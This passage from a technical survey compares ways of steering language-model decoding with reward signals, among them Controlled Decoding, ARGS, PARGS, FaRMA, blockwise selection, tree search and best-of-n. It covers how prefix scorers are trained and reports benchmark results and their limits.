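$$\pi_\lambda(z \mid y_{\le t}) \propto \pi_0(z \mid y_{\le t})\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[e^{\lambda s(y)} \mid y_{\le t}, z\right]$$

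Controlled Decoding averages the scores before taking the exponential, while exact tilting takes the exponential of each score first. At strength 2 in the A/B example, Controlled Decoding gives A a weight of $0.8\,e^{0.2} = 0.98$ and B a weight of $0.2\,e^{1.2} = 0.66$, so B has probability 0.40. Exact tilting gives A a weight of $0.8\,(0.9 + 0.1e^2) = 1.31$ and B a weight of $0.2\,(0.4 + 0.6e^2) = 0.97$, so B has probability 0.42.

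| Strength λ | B under Controlled Decoding | B under exact tilting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

The gap is small at strength 2 and large at strength 10. With strong steering, the program would nearly always reach one of the successful endings after A, so there is little reason to avoid A. The exact probability of B therefore levels off at the 0.60 that Bayes' rule gives. Controlled Decoding scores A as if the base model would finish the text unaided, so it almost never chooses A. This reduces variety and moves the output further from the base model than the goal requires. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level goal is more restrictive than the goal for whole texts.

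All these figures assume exact values. Suppose instead that the scorer correctly rates B at 0.6 but wrongly rates A at 0.9, and that the program applies Bayes' rule to the first token. The products are 0.72 for A and 0.12 for B, so the probability of A rises from 0.80 to 0.86. If the base model then finishes the text, success falls from the unsteered 20% to 17%, while the average score of the chosen token rises from 0.84 to 0.86. This is overoptimisation, and it occurs even if the test applied to finished texts is flawless. With the same test, picking the better of two finished texts would succeed 36% of the time.

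### Training a prefix scorer

The most direct training method is regression on outcomes. The base model writes complete answers, the terminal scorer scores them, and the prefix scorer learns to predict the final score from every prefix by minimising the squared error. A single outcome is a noisy label for an early prefix because the same opening can end well or badly, but the prediction that minimises the squared error is the average outcome, which is the prefix's value. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity assumptions, training on these outcomes converges to a stationary point of the loss that uses the true values.

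This result requires answers that the base model wrote itself. Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD; Deng and Raffel, 2023) runs a similar regression on existing labelled text. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) explains that RAD splits every text into all its prefixes, labels each with the score of the whole text and gives longer prefixes more weight. In a four-token text, the prefixes get 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the weight. This makes sense because the final label fits longer prefixes better. But the scorer learns how texts in the dataset tend to end. A scorer trained on internet comments predicts how a commenter would finish an insult, while the base model might finish the same words more mildly.

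A scorer can also learn from its own predictions. Mudgal and colleagues' variant CD-Q uses the averaging identity above, known in reinforcement learning as a Bellman equation. The training target for an unfinished prefix is the average of the scorer's current estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The target for a finished text is its actual score. Training can use stored text from any source and needs no new samples from the base model, but it does need the base model's probabilities. However, errors in the scorer's later estimates carry over to the targets for earlier prefixes. If the scorer rates A at 0.9 in the invented example, the target for the start of the text becomes 0.84, when the true value is 0.2.

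People usually supply comparisons rather than scores. A reward model learns from these comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that one answer beats another as $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the answers' scores, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, extend this training to prefixes. Their method, PARGS, cuts the preferred and rejected answers to the same length and trains the reward model to score the preferred answer's prefix higher. It does this for many lengths, but not all. On a summarisation task, a sample of prefixes 1.5 times the size of the original dataset worked about as well as larger samples.

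Each prefix gets the same win or loss label as its full answer, even if the losing answer had the better opening. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores determines the probability that an answer in the dataset with the first opening beats one with the second. The scorer still predicts how the finished text will be judged, but it predicts wins rather than average reward.

The same group later published a counterexample to its own method. Suppose the dataset contains three comparisons, in which the best answer beats a mediocre one and the mediocre one beats each of two bad ones that share the best answer's opening. The shared opening has won one comparison and lost two, so the scorer ranks it below the mediocre answer's opening and steers decoding away from the best answer.

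Rashid and colleagues construct a similar case against Controlled Decoding. One prefix leads with equal probability to a reward of 6 or −6, and another always leads to 4. Their average rewards are 0 and 4, so the second scores higher, although only the first can lead to the best answer. The 2025 paper therefore proposes scoring each prefix by its best possible completion. Its method, FaRMA, alternates between ordinary preference training on full answers and a second loss that trains the score of each prefix to match the highest score one token later.

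The paper calls the preference for the safe opening suboptimal, but this depends on what happens next. If the base model finishes the text unaided, the risky opening earns 0 on average and the safe one is the right choice. If later steering reliably finds the 6, the risky opening is better. The exact tilting formula covers both cases, because it implies that the correct value of a prefix at strength $\lambda$ is

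$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[e^{\lambda s(y)} \mid y_{\le t}\right]$$

This approaches the average reward as $\lambda$ goes to zero and the maximum as $\lambda$ grows, so the average suits weak steering and the maximum suits strong steering. In the example, the risky opening overtakes the safe one at a strength of about 0.34. But the maximum is harder to estimate safely, because the highest of thousands of noisy token scores tends to be an overestimate. This bias, known as the winner's curse, then becomes part of the training target.

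### Reward models that have seen only finished answers

Many designers already have a reward model trained on complete answers, and the cheapest plan is to apply it to prefixes unchanged. ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search), which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li presented in *ARGS* (2024), does this. At each position the program takes the $k$ most probable tokens, appends each one to the prefix and passes the result to the reward model $r$. It then picks the token $v$ with the highest combined score:

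$$\log \pi_0(v \mid y_{\le t}) + \lambda\, r(y_{\le t}, v)$$

Rashid and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model trained only on full answers can assign any score to a prefix. They treat the score of an answer as a sum of contributions from its tokens. Training fixes only the total for each full answer, and many sets of contributions give the same total and so the same training loss. In the extreme case, the last token contributes the whole score and the others contribute nothing. Such a reward model can score finished answers perfectly, but steering with it leaves the base model's choice of every token but the last unchanged.

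The theorem shows that training permits meaningless scores for prefixes, but a real network will not necessarily produce them. It may have learned features, such as rudeness or repetition, that apply to half an answer as well as to a whole one. Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of human-written summaries, cut most of them short and asked two people which of each pair looked more promising. The reward model's ranking matched these choices 80% of the time for complete summaries, and 50%, 43% and 50% of the time for summaries cut at a quarter, half and three quarters of their length. The rates for cut summaries are close to chance, but each length had only about ten pairs, minus those that the raters called ties. With so few cases, a moderately useful scorer could easily produce the same figures.

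The steering experiments were larger and used GPT2-large to summarize Reddit posts, Llama-2-7b for helpful and harmless dialogue, and Zephyr-7B for the varied instructions in the UltraFeedback dataset. A separate reward model, trained on full answers, evaluated 100 outputs per method.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
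| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Training on prefixes clearly helped with the summaries, where GPT-4 preferred PARGS to ARGS in 73% of cases. On UltraFeedback the advantage was barely significant ($p = 0.04$). When people compared the two methods on 20 UltraFeedback prompts, they preferred PARGS in 45% of cases and called 50% a tie. On dialogue, the difference between PARGS and ARGS could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.46$).

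The table is also evidence against a strong reading of the theorem. ARGS raised the summary reward from −0.11 to 1.57, which it could not have done if the reward model's scores for prefixes were arbitrary. It also beat Controlled Decoding, whose scorer learns a proper value function from base-model outcomes. A competing group ran that baseline and may have tuned it poorly, but in these experiments the sounder training target did not produce better steering.

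ARGS lowered scores in some other settings. For English-to-German translation, researchers trained the scorers on machine translations that people had corrected. ARGS lowered the BLEU score from 31.7 to 29.4, and the greedy version of PARGS raised it to 33.2, though each figure had a margin of about 3.5 points. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) tested how well steered models follow a developer's standing instructions. On a 1-to-5 scale, ARGS changed the judged score from 3.25 to 3.19 for a small Qwen model and from 3.91 to 4.00 for Llama-3.1-8B. So a scorer that has seen only finished answers sometimes gives useful information about prefixes, and a designer has to test whether it does.

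The theorem is a weaker objection to RAD. Rashid and colleagues' 2024 paper groups RAD with ARGS among methods whose reward model learns only from full answers, but it also describes RAD's token-by-token loss. Troshin and colleagues resolve the conflict by explaining that every prefix appears in RAD's training data with a label. RAD's scores for prefixes are therefore not arbitrary, although they reflect the dataset's writers rather than the base model.

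Training on prefixes does not recover the exact target either. Rashid and colleagues prove that the next-token rule of PARGS is proportional to a ratio of two distributions, one optimal for prefixes of the new length and the other for prefixes one token shorter. The two distributions solve different optimisation problems, so the rule does not correspond to a single optimum for whole texts. The researchers accept this because the exact rule is intractable.

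Their results also depend on the steering strength. In a separate run on the summaries with 10 candidates per token, the average reward rose from −0.02 at strength 0.5 to 3.88 at strengths 1.5 and 2.0, then fell to 2.65 at 2.5. With 15 candidates, the reward was still rising at 2.5. The fall resembles overoptimisation, but the paper gives only the judging model's scores for this run, so readers cannot check whether the steering scorer's own score kept rising.

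### One call per candidate or one call for all

ARGS, RAD and PARGS append each candidate token to the prefix and run the scorer on the result, so $k$ candidates require $k$ scorer calls for every token of output. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still uses this form of ARGS as a baseline, with 25 candidates. Rashid and colleagues estimated in 2024 that scoring 10 candidates adds 4.3 times the base model's computation for GPT2-large, but only 0.47 times for the much larger Llama-2-7b with the same scorer. Drawing 10 full answers adds 9 times that computation for either model.

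Those estimates are probably too low. They assume the scorer processes only one new token per call, which is realistic only if it can reuse its earlier work on the prefix. The scorer in those two setups, DeBERTa, processes text in both directions, so a new token can change its representation of every earlier token, and it has to process the whole prefix again for each candidate. RAD avoids this by using a scorer that processes text only from left to right.

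The alternative is a scorer that reads the prefix once and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary, just as a language model does with probabilities. FaRMA uses such a scorer because its training requires finding the highest score one token later, which would otherwise take a separate call for each token in the vocabulary. On the Reddit summaries, with Llama-3.2-1B as the base model and a scorer of the same size, ARGS made about 597 scorer calls per summary and FaRMA made 53. Current methods that score each candidate separately took an average of 19.4 seconds per summary, compared with 2.99 seconds for FaRMA.

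FaRMA also had a higher average reward (2.05) than ARGS (1.46) and PARGS (1.56), with standard errors between 0.15 and 0.19. The time saving comes from FaRMA's architecture, but FaRMA also changed the training target, so this comparison cannot show which of the two changes improved the output.

Scoring all tokens at once restricts what a scorer can represent. Troshin and colleagues compare two versions of RAD, the original and a one-pass version that scores token $v$ after prefix $x$ as

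$$\hat r(v \mid x) = \langle h(x), w \rangle + \langle h(x), W e(v) \rangle$$

Here $h(x)$ is a list of $d$ numbers that summarises the prefix, and $e(v)$ is a similar list for the token. The vector $w$ and the matrix $W$ are learned. The first term rates the prefix, and the second estimates how much the token changes that rating. In a table of these scores with one row for every possible prefix and one column for every token, each row must be a mixture of the same $d$ basic rows, and $d$ is far smaller than the vocabulary.

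Some goals do not fit into such a table. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a list of first and last names in which only some combinations are allowed. The right score for a last name then depends entirely on the first name before it, and $n$ names can require $n$ basic rows. Sentiment and toxicity are simpler, since an insulting word is insulting after most prefixes. Troshin and colleagues found that the original RAD scorers for these two properties had learned tables that tended to need fewer than $d$ basic rows, so the extra flexibility went unused.

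They then trained the one-pass version to imitate the original and used it to steer GPT-2 and Llama 2 models. The toxicity test used 10,000 prompts with 25 continuations each, and Perspective API, an outside classifier, scored the results. The two versions achieved nearly the same trade-off between low toxicity and fluency. For sentiment, the one-pass version did slightly better than the original. It did slightly worse when trained directly on the labelled data instead. Troshin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which scorers that process each candidate separately performed better, so the result may not extend beyond simple properties.

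A scorer can be cheaper still if it reuses the base model's internal state. Kim and colleagues train a small reward head that reads this state and scores the candidates from it. They measured the time per token on Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Method | Milliseconds per token | Relative to unsteered | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.4 | 1.00 | 2.9 |
| Reward head alone | 25.5 | 1.04 | 3.1 |
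| GenARM | 68.2 | 2.80 | 6.4 |
| ARGS | 125.0 | 5.13 | 10.2 |

GenARM scores all tokens in one pass of a separate language model. The reward head alone raised the judged score from 3.25 to 3.43, while GenARM reached 3.74. SyRuP's best result, 3.95, came from combining the head with a second signal, the change in the base model's token scores when the developer's instructions are present. Computing this signal takes another pass of the base model and brings the total time to 2.18 times that of unsteered decoding.

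Kim and colleagues train the head on the average of its token scores over a full response. The loss constrains only that average and not how credit is divided among the tokens, so the objection to ARGS applies here too. The improvement suggests that the network learned a reasonable division anyway.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, obtain token scores without training a separate scorer, provided that the designer has a fine-tuned copy of the base model. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on preference pairs and aims at the same kind of tilted distribution as $\pi_\lambda$. The score of a token is the logarithm of its probability under the fine-tuned copy divided by its probability under the original. If the fine-tuning reached its target exactly, this ratio would be

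$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda s(y)} \mid y_{\le t}, v\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda s(y)} \mid y_{\le t}\right]}$$

In the A/B example at strength 2, the ratio would be 2.12 for B and 0.72 for A. The ratio also avoids the ambiguity in the theorem about full-answer reward models, because token probabilities must sum to one at every position, so the probabilities of all complete texts determine the probability of each token.

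Real fine-tuning falls short of this ideal, especially for rare tokens. If it raises a meaningless token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the log-ratio is 4.6, while a sensible token that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 gets only 0.6. Berdoz and colleagues report that picking the highest ratio without restriction typically produces degenerate text. Their method first discards every token whose probability under the fine-tuned copy is less than a set fraction of the most probable token's.

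Every one-pass scorer has this problem to some degree, because it returns scores for thousands of tokens that never followed a similar prefix in training. Troshin and colleagues add a training penalty that pulls the second term of their formula towards zero for randomly chosen tokens, so that unfamiliar tokens stay close to their ranking under the base model. Restricting the choice to the base model's most probable candidates, as FUDGE and ARGS do to save computation, also helps, because a token outside that set cannot be chosen however high its score.

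### Two sources of error

Let $V_q$ be the expected value of the intended property after a prefix, $V_s$ the expected terminal proxy score, and $\hat V$ the number that the running discriminator returns. Its total error is

$$\hat V - V_q = (\hat V - V_s) + (V_s - V_q)$$

The term $V_s - V_q$ is the terminal scorer's error, averaged over the ways the base model might finish the text. Averaging cancels some chance errors but preserves systematic ones. If half the reviews that follow an opening are sarcastic and negative, and the classifier overrates each of those by 0.9 but scores the rest correctly, the opening's value is too high by 0.45. Running discriminators inherit this error because they learn to predict the terminal score.

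The term $\hat V - V_s$ is the estimation error, which a score for finished answers does not have. It can come from too little training data, from labelled text that the base model would not have written, or from a scorer that was never trained on prefixes. Steering can make the error larger. Rollouts train the scorer on prefixes from the unsteered base model, but strong steering produces prefixes that the base model would rarely write. The scorer is then applied to text unlike its training data, the same condition that led Pang and colleagues' summariser to write two-word summaries.

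A running discriminator also creates more chances to select a token because its score is mistakenly high. Best-of-10 compares 10 scores per answer, while steering a 100-token answer with 10 candidates at each position compares 1,000. Each choice matters less, and the base model's probabilities constrain it. But the program writes from left to right and does not go back, so it cannot fix a bad opening that a later score reveals.

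A designer can measure the estimation error without human labels by taking prefixes from steered output and having the base model finish each one 100 times. The terminal scorer then rates the finished texts, and the designer compares their average score with the discriminator's estimate for the prefix. For a success rate near 10%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, precise enough to catch a prefix wrongly rated at 0.9. The comparison treats the terminal scorer as correct, so it cannot detect the scorer's mistakes.

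## Which signal steers better on the same reward

A running discriminator adds its own estimation error to the terminal scorer's errors, but it can steer away from a bad opening before the base model has generated a whole answer from it. Only experiments can show which effect is larger. A fair experiment gives both signals the same reward and about the same computation. It also needs a held-out evaluator, which judges the output but played no part in steering it, because searching more intensively usually raises the proxy score whether or not the text improves. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

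### Early evidence from language GANs

Researchers faced a similar choice when they trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) to write text. In a GAN, a generator writes text and a discriminator learns to tell that text from human writing. The generator's reward is high when the discriminator gives its text a high probability of being human-written. Unlike steering during decoding, this training changes the generator's weights.

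de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, argue against giving the reward once per finished sentence. An untrained generator writes such poor sentences that the discriminator easily recognises all of them as fake. They all earn about the same low reward, so the generator has nothing to learn from. The researchers' model, ScratchGAN, uses a discriminator that reads from left to right and gives a reward after every token:

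$$r_t = 2D_t - 1$$

Here $D_t$ is the estimated probability that the prefix comes from human text, so the reward lies between −1 and 1. Each token also gets credit for the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting less. A token followed by low rewards therefore loses credit even if its own reward was high.

The researchers used a separate sentence encoder to convert generated and real sentences into lists of numbers, then measured the distance between the two distributions. ScratchGAN's distance from real news sentences was 0.015, compared with 0.084 for an earlier design, SeqGAN-step, without its usual pre-training. This is not evidence that per-token rewards beat terminal ones, because both designs use per-token rewards. The improvement came from other changes, especially larger training batches.

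The argument about sparse rewards only partly applies to decoding. A pre-trained base model already writes fluently, so its finished answers usually differ in score and best-of-n can pick a higher-scoring one. The argument holds when every finished answer fails, as with Yang and Klein's Shakespeare couplets.

de Masson d'Autume and colleagues also give a warning about judges. They trained a simple model that picks each word from the four before it. On BLEU-5, which counts matching runs of up to five words, it scored 20.67, almost as high as the real training text at 20.73, although its sentences were very poor.

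*To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) makes the comparison during decoding. One method extends several partial texts in parallel, as in beam search, and uses the discriminator to rerank them at each step. Another, best-of-n, samples complete texts and keeps the one that the discriminator rates most human. Either method can be left with only candidates that look machine-written, stepwise reranking because it committed to a bad opening and best-of-n because none of its samples were good.

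The paper's remedy is Monte Carlo tree search. Before it commits to a token, the program explores many possible continuations, scores them with the discriminator, and gives each prefix the highest score found among its continuations. The researchers prefer the maximum to the average because their discriminator is more accurate on longer text, and because a text that looks human as a whole must also have a human-looking beginning. The drawback is that a single overrated continuation can raise the value of every prefix leading to it, and lower scores found later cannot bring that value down.

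The experiments used T5-small, a small text-to-text model, to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and summaries of news articles. The researchers report that tree search made the output look more human and improved every automatic metric. One metric was a held-out discriminator, fine-tuned on the outputs of all the models but never used to steer any of them. It was included because a method guided by one discriminator could learn to score well on it without producing more human-like text. The held-out scores give some independent support for looking ahead, but the results are weaker evidence about people's preferences, since the other metrics measured word overlap with reference texts.

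### Selecting blocks

Mudgal and colleagues compared running and terminal signals on rewards closer to those used for chatbots. Their base model was a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and they fine-tuned a model of the same size as the prefix scorer. Besides tokenwise steering and best-of-n, they tested three ways of fine-tuning the base model on the reward: DPO, its variant IPO, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method.

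They also tested blockwise selection, which repeatedly samples $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each and keeps the one the prefix scorer scores highest. This is best-of-n when $M$ covers the whole answer, and it picks the highest-scoring of $K$ sampled tokens at each step when $M = 1$.

Blockwise selection can combine a good opening from one draw with a good middle from another, while best-of-n has to find both in the same draw. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the KL divergence from the base model is at most

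$$\left\lceil \frac{L}{M} \right\rceil \left(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right)$$

which is the best-of-n bound multiplied by the number of blocks. Take an answer of 96 tokens in three blocks, with six candidates for each. The bound is 2.88 nats, almost the same as the 2.93 nats for the best of 50 complete answers. But the base model generates only 576 tokens for the blocks, against 4,800 for the 50 answers.

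The first experiment rewarded replies to Reddit conversations by the logarithm of their length. The proxy and the property were identical, so no gaming was possible. Blockwise selection with 6 candidates reached about the same length and divergence as best-of-n with 50, using about one-eighth as many samples. This result is the example behind the paper's claim that blockwise selection can match the reward of best-of-n with up to ten times fewer samples. Tokenwise steering did worse than blockwise selection but gained more length per nat of divergence than DPO and IPO.

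The saving depended on how Mudgal and colleagues trained the prefix scorer. The scorer that learned from its own later predictions matched best-of-n, but the one trained by regression on final outcomes did much worse at selecting blocks. The researchers suspect the cause was its noisier length predictions. This is plausible because picking the highest-scoring block favors blocks whose scores are too high by chance (the winner's curse).

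### Helpfulness and summaries

On the other two rewards, the proxy and the intended property can differ. One reward model was trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless replies, and the other on preferences between summaries. A much larger PaLM 2 model was prompted to choose the better text between the steered output and the base model's. This judge belonged to the same model family as the scorers but was not used for steering.

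Tokenwise steering barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness over the fine-tuned models. Blockwise selection improved them substantially but did not match best-of-n at the same divergence. For summaries, blockwise selection beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-n. So on the tasks with a separate judge, the terminal reward gave the better trade-off.

Estimation error is a likely reason. The researchers tested the scorers on 1,500 pairs of finished replies with human preference labels. The terminal reward model picked the preferred reply in 70.9% of them, and the two prefix scorers did so in 62.9% and 63.1%. A perfect value function equals the reward once the text is complete, so uncertainty about the rest of the reply can't explain this gap. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the prefix scorers lost more than a third of the reward model's advantage over chance.

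However, best-of-n needs many more samples to reach the same divergence, so the two methods do not use equal compute. A more useful test for someone with a fixed amount of compute applied both methods to the same DPO-tuned model with four candidates each. Blockwise selection and best-of-n did equally well on helpfulness and harmlessness. The large saving seen on length did not appear in this test, although four candidates leave little room for a difference to show.

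Larger blocks generally gave a higher win rate for the same divergence, as the method came closer to scoring whole answers. Mudgal and colleagues did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens because the efficiency gain over best-of-n would disappear.

Gaming remains possible even with a separate judge. Steering towards helpfulness and harmlessness also made the replies longer, and the win rate fell when the researchers added a penalty to keep the length unchanged. The longer replies may have been more helpful, or the judge may have favoured length regardless of helpfulness. Human ratings of replies of similar length would help distinguish these explanations.

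The researchers also used the prefix scorer with other PaLM 2 models without retraining it. Blockwise selection was then on par with best-of-n on both length and helpfulness, although it had trailed on helpfulness with the original base model. This improvement is hard to explain, since one would expect a value function learned from one base model to do worse with another. The result still suggests that a designer may be able to upgrade the base model and keep the scorer.

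Fine-tuning can also reduce the number of samples needed. Blockwise selection from the DPO-tuned model with 8 candidates gave about the same win rate and total divergence as selection from the original model with 32. Fine-tuning accounted for about half of the total divergence of 5 nats, so decoding only had to add the rest.

### Tree search with a value network

Block selection looks ahead only to the end of the block. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) combines a value function with the deeper search that the GAN researchers had used. PPO trains one network to write the text and another, the value network, to estimate the reward still to come from each prefix, minus penalties for drifting from the original model. Developers usually discard the value network after training, but the paper's method, PPO-MCTS, uses it to guide decoding from the PPO-tuned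 model, whose weights stay fixed.

To choose one token, the program runs many simulations on a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts at the current prefix and moves down the tree, at every prefix $x$ taking the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$Q(x,v) + c\,\pi_0(v \mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(x)}}{1 + N(x,v)}$$

$Q$ is the average value so far after that token, minus the drift penalty, and $\pi_0$ here is the PPO-tuned model. $N(x)$ is the number of visits to the prefix, $N(x,v)$ is the number of visits to the continuation, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term favours tokens that are probable under the model but that the search has seldom tried.

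In an invented example, the search has visited a prefix 9 times and $c$ is 1. The token "bad" has probability 0.6, 7 visits and an average value of 0.2, so its total is $0.2 + 0.6 \times 3/8 = 0.43$. The token "person" has probability 0.1, one visit and a value of 0.5, so its total is $0.5 + 0.1 \times 3/2 = 0.65$. The next simulation follows "person", even though the model assigns it a much lower probability.

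When a simulation reaches an unexplored prefix, the program adds the most probable next tokens to the tree and scores the prefix with the value network. It then updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, it chooses the next token according to how often the search visited each option. Averaging reduces the effect of a single overrated prefix, whereas taking the maximum, as in the GAN study, would not. Averaging helps only partly, because the search returns more often to prefixes with high values.

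Liu and colleagues first tested this on sentiment. They used GPT2-large, tuned with PPO against a sentiment classifier, to write up to 20 tokens of positive text after negative prompts and negative text after positive ones. With 50 simulations per token, tree search raised the success rate from 52% to 87% for positive text and from 65% to 91% for negative text. Both gains are in the proxy score, because the researchers treated the reward classifier as the final objective.

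Human ratings support part of the gain. Crowdworkers compared the output of tree search with ordinary samples from the same PPO-tuned model on 200 prompts. Some comparisons were ties.

| Question | Positive: tree search | Positive: ordinary sampling | Negative: tree search | Negative: ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the desired sentiment | 49% | 27% | 47% | 29% |
| More fluent | 50% | 37% | 34% | 44% |
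| More on topic | 37% | 44% | 30% | 50% |

The raters agreed that the sentiment had improved, so the search was not merely exploiting the classifier. But they found the text less relevant to the prompt whether the target sentiment was positive or negative, and less fluent when it was negative. These ratings contradict the claim in the paper's summary that the method maintained fluency and topicality. The classifier measured only sentiment, so its score could not reflect the drop in relevance and fluency.

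The gains on other tasks were mostly smaller. In a toxicity test, the search reduced the worst score among 25 continuations by 34%, and raters found its text less toxic in 27% of comparisons, against 19% for ordinary sampling. They also judged it more on topic, so the search did not reduce relevance on every task. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA chatbot, the search raised the average reward only from 1.72 to 1.75, but it raised the win rate with human judges by 5 percentage points.

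### The baseline that used the wrong scorer

The main comparison with best-of-n makes the running signal look stronger than it is. For positive sentiment, picking the best of 50 finished texts succeeded 51% of the time, slightly less than not selecting at all, because the value network made the selection, not the sentiment classifier. Liu and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that PPO does not train the value network to match the reward of a finished text. ARGS has the reverse problem, since it applies a scorer of finished answers to prefixes.

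The appendix contains the missing baseline and a version of tree search in which the classifier scores prefixes directly. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and lower values suggest more fluent text.

| Method for positive sentiment | Scorer | Success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | None | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-n | Value network | 51.5% | 3.56 |
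| Best-of-n | Sentiment classifier | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Stepwise choice | Value network | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| Tree search | Sentiment classifier | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| Tree search | Value network | 86.7% | 3.42 |

Tree search's advantage shrinks from 35 points to about 15 when it is compared with the proper terminal baseline. The fairest test of when to score compares best-of-n and tree search using the same classifier. In that test, scoring prefixes during the search beats scoring finished texts by 9 points. All these figures are differences in the proxy score. The human raters never compared tree search with best-of-n, so their ratings can't independently show which signal steers better.

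A running score without search did worse than the terminal reward. The stepwise method scored the 10 most probable tokens with the value network and sampled from those scores. It ignored the model's probabilities among the 10, which may explain the poor fluency. Controlled Decoding multiplies the scores by those probabilities, so this comparison puts tokenwise steering at a disadvantage. With 10 simulations per token, tree search succeeded between 63% and 84% of the time, depending on the temperature settings, so the size of its advantage depends on tuning as well as on looking ahead.

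The 72% for best-of-n is surprisingly low, given that single draws succeed 52% of the time. As with the competition mathematics problems, the chance of success probably varies greatly between prompts. If this version also drew 50 texts and the same classifier chose and judged them, more than a quarter of the pools contained no success. Tree search can help in such cases because it builds continuations that the model would rarely write on its own.

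Whether a model that scores finished text also works on prefixes depends on the property it scores. Sentiment can show in a single phrase, but half a reply may give little idea of how helpful the whole will be. On sentiment, the classifier did nearly as well as the value network. In the chatbot test, tree search with the reward model on prefixes lowered the average reward from 1.72 without steering to 1.70, and the stepwise method lowered it to 0.89.

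The search also takes roughly 100 times as long as ordinary sampling, given 50 simulations per token and two networks of equal size, although the program can reuse part of the tree for the next token. That is about twice the computation of drawing 50 texts, which can be done in parallel, whereas each simulation builds on earlier ones.

More fine-tuning is an alternative if the designer can change the weights. Training with PPO for nine times as many additional steps brought the success rate to 86%, about the same as tree search, but perplexity rose to 4.12. Tree search on a model trained for four times as many additional steps reached 96%, with a perplexity of 3.72. Again, the classifier measured success, so these figures do not measure how much of the extra gain a reader would notice.

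### When Controlled Decoding did not help

Later experiments with newer models showed that a value function can fail completely. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) mainly studied how to reshape a reward before using it. As baselines, they ran ordinary Controlled Decoding and ARGS on two 8-billion-parameter models, with prompts from HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant) and SHP (questions from Reddit). The table gives the average reward.

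| Base model and prompts | Unsteered | Controlled Decoding | ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | No improvement | 1.87 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, SHP | 1.62 | No improvement | 2.97 |

To investigate the Llama failure on the HH-RLHF prompts, the researchers trained a value function on 10,000 prompts with 10 replies each, sampled from the Llama model and scored by the Skywork reward model. They used it to steer replies to 1,000 test prompts. The average reward fell quickly as they raised the steering strength, even at low strengths. When they replaced Skywork with another reward model, UltraRM, steering did little damage, but the best setting raised the reward by only 0.06.

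Doubling the training data did not help, and neither did changing the learning rate or the network architecture, even to the architecture that had worked with Qwen. There was room for improvement, since ARGS, which needs no value function, raised the reward by more than 2 points on the same prompts. So the signal with the weaker theoretical basis did better in all four settings, as it had in Rashid and colleagues' dialogue and summary experiments.

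Wang and colleagues suggest that the value function did not generalise because replies to the training prompts differed too much from replies to the test prompts. Repeated completions by the Llama model could test this conjecture. Large estimation errors on test prefixes and small ones on training prefixes would support it.

The paper calls the failure a fundamental limitation of Controlled Decoding in this setting, and the qualification matters because the same procedure worked with Qwen. Differences from the original experiments also make the failure less surprising. The 2026 experiments steered single tokens, but Mudgal and colleagues had already found little gain in helpfulness from tokenwise steering and substantial gains from selecting blocks. Their prefix scorer was also a fine-tuned language model, while the Qwen value function was a network on top of the base model's last layer.

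The table's rewards come from the same reward models that guided the output, so ARGS's lead is in the proxy score. To check for gaming, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare ARGS with unsteered Qwen3-8B on 300 HH-RLHF prompts. They saw no sign of gaming at low strength. At higher strengths, the average reward kept rising, while the share of replies that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unsteered ones fell below 40%. They chose the strengths for their main experiments to avoid this decline, so the table shows running signals at favourable settings.

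### Choosing between the signals

These results support starting with best-of-n for helpfulness, summary quality and other properties that depend on the whole answer. It did about as well as the alternatives or better when a separate model judged the output, and it needs no prefix scorer. Rashid and colleagues' results for dialogue and general instructions also support this choice.

Blockwise selection makes sense when users need to see the answer as it appears, or when answers are long and good ones are rare. The designer should start with blocks as long as the acceptable delay allows, and compare the result with best-of-n at the same number of generated tokens. If the prefix scorer ranks finished answers noticeably worse than the terminal scorer, shorter blocks are unlikely to help.

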